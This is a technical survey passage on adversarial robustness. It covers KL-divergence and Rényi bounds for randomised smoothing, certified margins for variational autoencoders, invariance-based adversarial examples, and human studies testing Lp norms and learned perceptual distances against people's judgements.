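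Synthetic activations with the same covariance as real ones are still not realistic. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Real activations generally grew longer as they passed through the layers, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer, a threshold on this growth separated the two with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. Over further layers, the growth of the synthetic activations approached that of the real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model correcting the synthetic activations.

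The choice of baseline also affects experiments that don't measure KL. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and tested whether the model could report where they had added it. As a control, they used isotropic random vectors of the same length. Qwen located these in 0.84% of trials, Llama in 6.71% and Gemma in none, far less often than they located the concepts. The study concludes that the models respond to what the researchers added, not merely to a disturbance. But the isotropic vectors may have affected the later layers too little for the models to report them. A mixture of real activations, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter control.

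## Guarantees that turn an input norm into a bound on the output

If we add random noise to an image before classifying it, a formula ties the two measures together. Let the noise be Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every input value. The clean image x becomes a random image centred on x, and the perturbed one becomes a random image centred on x + δ. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

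KL = ‖δ‖₂² / (2σ²).

If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to an image and to a copy perturbed by δ, the KL divergence between the two noisy images is ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²), in either order. The same formula applies to Gaussian latent codes with equal standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, every perturbation of L2 norm 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.08 nats, whatever its direction. The Fisher information matrix of the noisy image is I/σ², a multiple of the identity, so norm and divergence rank all perturbations in the same order.

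So far this only compares inputs. The data-processing inequality extends it to outputs: if we process two random variables in the same way, the KL divergence between them cannot grow. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, prove it by splitting one divergence in two ways. Let u be the noisy image and v the label the network gives it. The divergence between the joint distributions of u and v, with and without the attack, is

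KL(u) + KL(v given u) = KL(v) + KL(u given v).

The network treats a given noisy image identically whether or not an attacker was involved, so KL(v given u) is zero. KL(u given v) cannot be negative, so KL(v) ≤ KL(u). The divergence between the label distributions is therefore at most ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) for any network.

The output distribution here is the share of noisy copies that receive each label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* that it differs from the softmax probabilities. Rescaling the scores by a temperature does not change these shares, because each copy keeps its label.

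A small L2 norm therefore guarantees a small output divergence, but the converse is false. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label has zero divergence under perturbations of any size.

### How much divergence a label flip needs

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network by adding noise to the input many times and returning the label the network predicts most often. To change that label, an attacker has to make another class at least as frequent as the leading one.

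Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest label probabilities on the clean image. The cheapest way to flip the label is to bring these two classes level, since any other rival starts further behind. With the clean distribution first, the divergence is smallest when both classes receive the average (p₁ + p₂)/2 and the other classes keep their probabilities. This costs

p₁ ln( 2p₁/(p₁+p₂) ) + p₂ ln( 2p₂/(p₁+p₂) ).

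With the perturbed distribution first, the cheapest tie gives both classes a probability proportional to √(p₁p₂) and leaves the others in proportion to their old values. Rescaling everything to sum to 1 means dividing by 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)², and the cost is

−ln( 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² ).

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the label cannot change if the KL divergence between the noisy input distributions is below 0.368 nats in the first direction or 0.511 nats in the second. Setting ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) equal to a divergence D gives a guaranteed radius of σ√(2D), which is 0.86σ for the first direction and 1.01σ for the second. Both guarantees hold, so we can use the larger radius.

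Zhang and Liang use a simpler condition. They bound total variation by √(KL/2) and conclude that the label cannot change if the KL divergence is below half the square of the margin, p₁ − p₂. In the example, this limit is 0.32 nats, which gives a radius of 0.80σ. The radius is σ times the margin, so it cannot exceed σ, however consistent the labels are.

Li and colleagues prove their bound for the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences indexed by an order α. The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it equals α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) between the two noisy images. Their method tries every order above 1 and keeps the largest radius.

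### What KL loses

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius by asking a more specific question. Among all classifiers that give the leading label to a share p₁ of the noisy copies of x, which gives it to the fewest noisy copies of x + δ? The answer is a classifier with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. On the perturbed image, its share for the leading label is

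Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The general radius is

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from p₁ and p₂ alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities on x changes its label.

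The next table compares the radii for two classes, in units of σ.

| p₁ and p₂ | Squared margin | KL, clean first | KL, perturbed first | Best Rényi order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.80 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.35 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

The radius from the first KL direction hardly grows once the network is consistent. Even if p₁ were 1, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, would be enough for a tie, which limits the radius to 1.18σ. In the other direction, the divergence needed for a tie grows without limit as p₂ approaches zero, because the attacker has to make a very rare class common.

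The remaining gap to the exact radius comes from the data-processing step. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the worst classifier reaches a tie when the perturbation has length 1.28σ. At that point, the KL divergence is 0.82 nats between the distributions of noisy images but only 0.51 nats between the label distributions. Reducing each noisy image to one of two labels loses the other 0.31 nats. The KL argument has to allow for a network that loses nothing, which is impossible here, so it guarantees a radius of only 1.01σ.

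### Smoothing in practice

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They use a lower confidence limit for p₁, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is too large. This method caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the confidence limit is only about 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

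They trained the underlying networks on noisy images because an ordinary network classifies such images badly. The table shows the share of 500 ImageNet photographs that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius, using the best noise level they tried.

| L2 radius | Correct without attack | Correct with guarantee | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
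| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but lowers accuracy on clean images. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

The guarantee covers the label but not the output distribution. A perturbation just inside the radius can reduce the leading class's share of noisy copies from 90% to just over half. Cohen and colleagues note that their prediction procedure uses fewer samples and abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to make the classifier abstain.

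### Why L-infinity budgets fare worse on large images

Gaussian noise protects against L2 perturbations. To cover an L-infinity budget ε, the guarantee has to include the perturbation that changes all d input values by ε, whose L2 norm is ε√d. The divergence bound becomes dε²/(2σ²), which grows in proportion to d.

With σ = 0.25, changing every value by 1/255 amounts to 0.87σ on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The smoothed classifier is safe against this change if about 81% of noisy copies receive the right label. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change amounts to 6.1σ, which is more than the 3.8σ that can be certified with 100,000 samples. A change of 8/255 amounts to 7σ on the smaller image and 49σ on the larger, so it can't be certified for either with that many samples.

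A fixed L2 radius covers a smaller L-infinity change as resolution rises, but larger images can tolerate more noise, which offsets part of this loss. Cohen and colleagues consider a network that first averages every two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so an image with twice as many pixels per side can take twice the noise and have twice the L2 radius. The L2 norm of a uniform change also doubles, so the guarantee covers the same L-infinity budget as before, and the network discards the extra detail.

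Zhang and Liang tried to reduce the divergence before the image reaches the network. Their randomised discretisation adds Gaussian noise, then replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few colours chosen from a noisy sample of the image's pixels. A pixel close to one of these colours usually gets that colour whether or not an attacker has changed it.

Suppose a grey pixel has the value 0.05, the available shades are 0 and 1, and σ is 0.15. If an attack raises the pixel to 0.15, the divergence after adding noise alone is 0.22 nats. The noisy pixel has a 0.1% chance of becoming white before the attack and a 1.0% chance after it, so the divergence after discretisation is only 0.006 nats, nearly 40 times smaller. Discretisation reduces the divergence much less for a pixel halfway between the two shades.

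On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, a network was 94.4% accurate with discretisation and 12.0% accurate undefended. The next table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| L-infinity budget | Undefended | Gaussian noise | Noise and discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.0% | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| 2/255 | 6.0% | 29.9% | 46.0% |
| 4/255 | 2.3% | 11.4% | 29.4% |

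The proven guarantees are far weaker. On ImageNet, combining noise with discretisation cut the divergence bound to about a third of the bound for noise alone, but both defences could certify images only for perturbation budgets below a tenth of one brightness step. Zhang and Liang attribute this to adding up a separate bound for every pixel. On MNIST, shrinking the image first raised the certified accuracy because there were fewer bounds to add up, but it lowered the accuracy under attack.

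The measured accuracies could be too high because discretisation has no useful gradient, so the attack had to use a smooth approximation of it. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified bound and the measured accuracy, and on ImageNet that gap is very wide.

### Robustness defined as a bounded divergence

*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) defines robustness by the divergence itself, which the work described so far uses as a step towards a guarantee about the label. A randomised classifier is robust if its output distributions on x and x + δ stay within a fixed divergence of each other for every permitted δ. The paper proves that adding noise from the exponential family, which includes Gaussian noise, makes a classifier robust in this sense, and it bounds how much an attack can reduce accuracy.

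Such a bound holds for a classifier that adds noise once and returns the resulting label, without a vote. An attack can reduce its chance of being right by at most the total variation between the label distributions on the clean and perturbed inputs. Since total variation is at most √(KL/2), this reduction is at most ‖δ‖₂/(2σ). A perturbation of length σ/2 can thus reduce accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. Computing the total variation between the two Gaussians directly gives 20 points, so the KL bound is again looser.

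*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) uses the Rényi divergence to bound the error rate under attack in two ways, either by multiplying the ordinary error rate by a factor or by adding an amount to it. The first bound is simplest at infinite order, where a divergence of ε means that no label's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^ε. For example, an error rate of 2% stays below 3.3% when ε is 0.5. Gaussian noise cannot give a finite bound at infinite order, because its Rényi divergence grows in proportion to the order, but Laplace noise can if we measure δ by the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

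These bounds are informative only for a network that is accurate under noise, since a classifier that always gives the same label also satisfies the definition.

In 2020, Dvijotham and colleagues generalised the argument to all f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. KL and total variation are examples. As *CRFL* (2021) describes it, their method considers every distribution within a given f-divergence of the distribution of noisy copies of x, including many that no shift of the image could produce, and finds the one that is worst for the predicted label. Finding that distribution is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. For KL with the perturbed distribution as its first argument, the solution is the second label-flip formula above.

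Including those extra distributions makes the guarantee looser than the exact radius, but the method can be used where the exact argument is too hard. *CRFL* applies it to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and some may plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. It adds the noise to the model's parameters instead of the image, and the distance the attacker can move those parameters replaces ‖δ‖₂.

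*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) gives the same reason for using divergences. Cohen's approach requires the ratio between the two noise distributions to have a manageable form, which it usually has only for simple kinds of noise. The paper's smoothing method mixes many possible random changes to the training data, which makes the ratio too complicated. Any change to the noise or the attacker's powers would also require a new derivation by hand. The goal is a procedure that constructs the guarantee automatically from a description of the noise and the attacker's powers.

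*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds noise to both the weights and the input, and derives its certificate from the KL divergence between their joint distributions with and without the attack. If the two noises are independent, the weight noise adds nothing to this divergence, because the attack doesn't change its distribution. The weight noise then affects the guarantee only by changing how often the noisy network predicts each label.

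### Autoencoders: a margin for reconstructions

A variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a reconstruction rather than a label, and almost any change to the image alters the reconstruction slightly, so a guarantee has to specify how much change is acceptable. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) calls a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within an L2 distance r of the original reconstruction. The probability is over the random draw of the latent code. The margin at an input x is the largest L2 norm below which every perturbation meets this condition.

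Here the encoder's own noise does the smoothing. Let p be the probability that a reconstruction of the clean image falls within r of the one decoded from its mean code. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's mean with respect to the image. For small perturbations, the margin is at least

(smallest σ) × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖,

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. This is Cohen's radius in the latent space, divided by ‖J‖ to turn a shift of the code into a change of the image. With a smallest σ of 0.1, p = 0.9 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.26.

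By the same argument, if an attack shifts the means and leaves σ unchanged, the VAE remains r-robust as long as the KL divergence between the encoder's output distributions for the clean and perturbed inputs is below ½Φ⁻¹(p)². This limit is 0.82 nats for p = 0.9 and 4.8 nats for p = 0.999. The attacks on face photographs in NVAE produced average KL divergences of 270 nats or more, far above these limits.

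The margin formula uses two approximations. It treats the encoder's mean as linear around x, which is exact for a piecewise linear network only if the perturbation stays within one linear piece. It also ignores any effect of the attack on σ. Camuto and colleagues support the second approximation with attacks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which changes to the mean caused most of the damage. For five networks and 25 images, the formula's value also rose almost linearly with margins they estimated numerically.

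Larger encoder noise should widen the margin, and adding a constant to σ during training did so. Raising β also widened the margin, because it increased σ and reduced ‖J‖. Too much noise, however, spoils the reconstructions by itself. Once p falls below one half, the VAE is no longer r-robust even without an attack.

### Guarantees fixed before training

The margin of Camuto and colleagues depends on quantities that can only be measured after training. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* instead limits how sensitive the networks can become. A network has Lipschitz constant M if its output never moves more than M times as far as its input. The method keeps each layer's weight matrix from stretching any vector, then scales the layer's output by a fixed factor. The product of these factors across all layers is M.

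Let the decoder have constant a and the encoder's mean constant b, and fix the standard deviations σ in advance. The proof bounds the average squared distance between a clean and a perturbed code, then uses the fact that a quantity can exceed twice its average at most half the time. For every input, the margin is at least

(1/b) √( ½(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ),

provided the expression under the root is positive. A second bound, based on the distribution of squared Gaussian distances, is sometimes larger.

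The paper's tests on MNIST use r = 8. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a margin of 0.22 when both constants are 5 and 0.053 when both are 10. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a margin of 0.22 covers a change of about 2/255 in every pixel. The reconstruction may change by an L2 distance of 8, which is enough to turn 64 pixels from black to white. The guarantee holds for every possible image, but it allows the output to change 36 times as much as the input.

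In this formula, more noise always reduces the margin, but in Camuto and colleagues' formula, more noise can increase it. Their argument uses the overlap between the clean and perturbed codes, which grows with σ. The Lipschitz argument uses only the distance between two separately drawn codes, which noise increases. In the experiments, ‖σ‖ had little effect on the estimated margins compared with the Lipschitz constants.

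The estimated margins were larger than the guaranteed ones in every test, often much larger. The constrained VAEs also had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE. The useful constants lay between about 5 and 10. Reconstructions were too poor below that range, and the networks were no more robust than ordinary ones above it.

### Bounding the distance to the prior

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, instead certify the VAE's training objective. This objective, which includes the KL from the encoder's distribution to the prior, is a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood under the model. An attacker tries to lower it so that an ordinary image looks improbable.

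The method, interval bound propagation, works directly with an L-infinity budget. Each pixel starts with a range from x − ε to x + ε. At every layer, the method computes the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, by combining the extremes of its inputs according to the signs of the weights. The encoder ends with a range for each μ and σ. The KL to the prior is

½ Σ ( μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1 ),

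and each term is largest at an end of its range. If μ lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and σ between 0.8 and 1.1, that coordinate contributes at most 0.168 nats. The ranges then continue through the decoder to bound the likelihood.

Condessa and Kolter trained VAEs to maximise this guaranteed value. The table shows averages on test images, where higher is better.

| Training budget (L-infinity) | MNIST, clean | MNIST, guaranteed | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, guaranteed |
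|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.4 | −28.4 | −76.1 | −76.1 |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 | −44.4 | −105.2 | −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

On ten MNIST digits, an attack with a budget of 0.1 lowered the objective from −28.3 to −114.0 for the standard VAE, but only from −41.3 to −50.1 for the VAE trained at that budget. The second VAE generated blurrier images, however. The guarantee also becomes loose on CIFAR-10, because the method lets every unit take its worst value at once, even when no single image could produce all those values.

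A bound on the KL to the prior does not limit the output divergence between the clean and perturbed images. Two codes with means of 3 and −3 and a σ of 0.1 are each 6.3 nats from the prior but 1,800 nats from each other. The full certificate also requires the reconstruction to match the perturbed image, which rules out many such changes, but it compares the output only with the attacked input, not with the original output.

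## Changes that people see and the model ignores

A guarantee that a network's output stays constant within a norm ball (all inputs within a given distance of x) is useful only if every input in the ball should get the same output. If one of them should get a different output, a network with constant output gets it wrong, yet its output divergence is close to zero, as it is for a robust network.

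*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input altered so that people label it differently but the network's output stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's label but not the one people give.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives a simple case. Some digit classifiers first round every pixel to 0 or 1. Suppose an attacker adds a stroke to a handwritten 1 by raising black background pixels from 0 to 0.4. A person sees a grey stroke and may read a 4, but rounding removes the stroke, so the rest of the network receives the same image as before and the KL divergence is zero. If all the pixels start at 0 or 1, the divergence is zero for every perturbation with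 an L-infinity norm below 0.5. The robustness score of Yu and colleagues, which divides 1 by the largest divergence within the budget, is then infinite.

### Different images with identical outputs

In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and his co-authors found the same failure in image classifiers that do no rounding. They built an invertible network, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can also run backwards. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image.

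Each new image looked like the one that supplied the unused numbers, but its 1,000 class probabilities were exactly those of the other image. The KL divergence between the network's outputs for two images of entirely different objects was therefore zero. The network's error rate of 29.5% was close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. An ordinary ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, but using a gradient search to match its class scores approximately revealed the same failure.

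A classifier has to ignore most changes to its input, because most of them do not affect the correct label, but it makes mistakes when it also ignores changes that do. In an artificial problem from the 2019 paper, a classifier has to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier uses only 490 of the coordinates but is still almost perfectly accurate on test data. An attacker can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ten unused coordinates, a distance of about 0.70, and the output stays the same.

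Jacobsen and his co-authors blame the usual classification loss, which does not reward a network for using more features than it needs. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them, but it misclassified 74% of test images without the extra pixel. They also tried a loss that penalizes information about the class in the unused numbers. In the invertible network, this reduced the error rate from 57% to 35%.

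### Digits that change within the budget

The images with identical outputs could differ by any amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the same failure within the norm budgets used to test robustness on MNIST.

For each test digit, the algorithm searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. To keep the L0 norm small, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried adding only some of the clusters to the original. A generative model picked the most plausible result. Successful images differed from the original in an average of 25.9 of 784 pixels. For an L-infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.4, the algorithm moved every pixel as far towards the other digit as the budget allowed. The search did not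 use the networks under test.

The researchers made 100 images this way for each budget, and one researcher also edited 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered.

| Change | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

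According to the paper, an image counts as changed if at least 70% of its labellers choose the same new digit. But for the L0 images it reports 55 changed, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107. For what appears to be the same experiment, the 2019 paper gives 48 changed images in its text and 55% in its table. The 55 probably includes images where the new digit received the most votes but less than 70% of them.

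The next table compares two ways of scoring the same networks. The standard test counts how often a network keeps the original label under an ordinary attack. The other test uses only images that people relabelled and counts how often the network gives the new label. ABS models each digit with a variational autoencoder, and Binary-ABS also rounds the pixels.

| Network | Keeps label, L0 attack (25 pixels) | Agrees with people, L0 | Keeps label, L-infinity attack (0.3) | Agrees with people, L-infinity 0.3 |
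|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| L0-Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| PGD-trained, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| PGD-trained, L2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

For the relabelled images, the labels from the two networks that did best under the ordinary L-infinity attack never matched the labels people gave. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that defending a network against one kind of attack makes it more vulnerable to the other.

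The comparison with the undefended network is less certain. The last column covers only 21 images, so each image changes the result by about five percentage points. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 images, slightly less often than ABS and the PGD network trained on L-infinity attacks. Both papers report the same L0 figures for those two networks. Whether defended networks do worse than undefended ones therefore depends partly on which undefended network is used.

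A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the architecture fixed and varying only the training budget. As the budget rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks resisted ordinary attacks better, but their labels matched people's labels less often. The network trained at 0.2 had almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, where its accuracy was 6%, but it already did worse than an undefended network on the relabelled images.

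The failure can also affect networks with a proof of robustness. Huan Zhang and co-authors published a digit classifier in 2019 with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched 12% of the time. A network that always gives the original label would match people equally often, since people relabelled 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but in it the original label is defined as the right answer for every image in the ball.

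These experiments record labels, not probabilities, so they do not show that the divergence was close to zero. If a ten-class network starts out certain, the probability of its top class can fall to just over 10% without changing the label, which allows a divergence of up to 2.3 nats. Some of the networks may have become less confident as the digits changed. The divergence is exactly zero in the rounding example and for the invertible network.

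### Why the right budget may not exist

For any image, there is a smallest perturbation that changes the label people give it. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A network trained to keep its label when up to 25 pixels of this 3 change learns to label the 5 as a 3. A limit below 20 pixels avoids this error, but leaves the network unprotected against harmless changes to more pixels, such as a slight shift of the whole digit.

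If some harmless change is larger than some change of content, every budget either excludes the harmless change or allows the change of content. Training penalties on output divergence, such as the one in TRADES, have the same problem because they are smallest when the output is constant throughout the ball, even if the ball contains images with different content.

A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. They call a distance aligned if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to x than any image with a different label. Given an aligned distance, we could classify every image correctly by storing one example per class and choosing the nearest. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 if two images receive the same label and 1 otherwise.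 This distance compares the classifier's outputs, so a measure based on a network's outputs is guaranteed to be aligned only if the network makes no mistakes.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the failure on MNIST because the digits are centred and cleaned up, and the test set contains few images that lie between classes. A network can rely on features that predict the label in this collection but not in general. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 and hardly changes under a perturbation of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such features less useful and made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

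This evidence comes from large perturbation budgets. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the 8/255 common for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations, and they expect the trade-off to appear on other datasets as networks become more robust. They cite CIFAR-10 defences that aim to resist perturbations of 32/255, which earlier work showed can be large enough to turn an image of one class into another.

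Small objects are the clearest problem in photographs. In the 2019 paper's picture of a tennis ball, a nearly invisible perturbation has an L2 norm of 24.3, while the change that replaces the ball with a strawberry has a norm of 23.2.

### Testing norms on people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the usual assumption about norms into two claims. The first is that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that all images that look alike are close together. The second is that a small norm is sufficient, meaning that all images that are close together look alike.

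Small rotations and shifts disprove the first claim. Sharif and his co-authors take two examples from earlier work, in which a classifier labeled a slightly moved image of a dog "cat" and one of a horse "truck". Each altered image looks almost the same as the original, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values differ. The change has an L2 norm of at least 15.83 and an L-infinity norm of at least 0.87.

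To test the second claim, the researchers asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. Each person saw only one kind of image: unaltered images, images with attacks meant to be invisible to people, or images with equally small changes meant to mislead people as well as the network. For the L0 test, the researchers edited 75 digits by hand. For the L2 and L-infinity tests, they used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs each. They steered the search towards images similar in structure to the original for the invisible attacks, and towards dissimilar ones for the misleading changes. They did this by choosing the starting image in the L2 test and by adjusting the image after every step in the L-infinity test.

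| Norm and size | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attack meant to be invisible | Accuracy, change meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The edited digits clearly looked like other digits, since people were almost always wrong about the original label but still rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5. Average confidence was only about 3 on the photographs that misled people, so many of those photographs may have become hard to recognise rather than acquired a new label. The L-infinity attack that was supposed to be invisible also reduced people's accuracy by 12 points.

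Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might be sufficient for similarity. Their L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and they chose the L2 limit of 6 themselves because they found no accepted upper bound. Their method also misses changes that people notice but do not affect the label.

They also measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares patterns of brightness and contrast and is related to the score that Kuzina and colleagues used for reconstructions. SSIM was only 0.36 for the slightly moved horse, but 0.95 for two portraits of different people, in which the faces had been swapped. Adding noise to one of these portraits gave 0.87, so by this measure swapping the face changed the image less than adding noise did.

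### Comparing perturbations of equal norm

Two attacks that use the same norm and budget can produce perturbations that look different. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. With a budget of 4, an attacker can change four values by 1 each or 64 values by 1/16 each. The L2 norm is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) keeps the L1 budget fixed but limits how much any single value may change, applying this cap at every step of the search. Across three attacks and six combinations of network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less always preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. The median peak change fell by 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values.

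A capped attack might also use less of its budget and so produce a smaller perturbation overall. To control for this, the researchers measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The capped perturbations were still more spread out.

Shirian and colleagues treat visibility as a separate question. On ImageNet, they used LPIPS and DISTS, which measure the distance between images using neural network features. Both distances were lower at selected caps. They take this as evidence of lower measured distortion, but do not claim that people would fail to notice the changes.

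In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 and held the attack's effect constant by choosing each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between changing few pixels and changing the image smoothly. The researchers did not test whether people find such perturbations harder to see.

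### Distances learned from human judgements

Learned perceptual distances, such as LPIPS, are a third measure beside the norm and the output divergence. To test such a distance, researchers show people a reference image and two alternatives, and ask which alternative is more similar to the reference. The distance scores higher the more often it picks the same alternative as people do, and guessing would match them half the time.

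An image encoder can provide such a distance without any training on these judgements. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) uses √(1 − s), where s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. It compares ordinary CLIP and DINO encoders with versions fine-tuned by FARE or TeCoA at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

The table shows how often the distances matched people's judgments on two image collections. NIGHTS contains generated images that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects. BAPPS contains small image patches with distortions. The attack changes each value in the reference image by up to 4/255.

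| Encoder | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP, TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO, original | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO, FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Adversarial training brought the encoders closer to human judgement, even without an attack, but had the opposite effect on MNIST. The perturbation budgets may explain the difference, because a perturbation of 4/255 rarely changes what a photograph shows, whereas one of 0.3 can change which digit an image shows. The tasks also differ, since one is to choose the more similar of two images and the other is to name what an image shows.

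Another experiment by Croce and colleagues is more relevant to invariance. Starting from a plain grey image, they changed the pixels to bring its embedding as close as possible to that of a photograph. With the original CLIP, the result was meaningless noise, so an image that looks nothing like the photograph can have a very similar embedding. With the robust encoder, the result had recognisable content from the photograph. Tramèr and colleagues cite a similar finding that, for robust classifiers, it is hard to find images of different classes with nearly equal scores. A robust network can therefore be less prone to this failure over the whole space of images but more prone to it inside the ball used for training.

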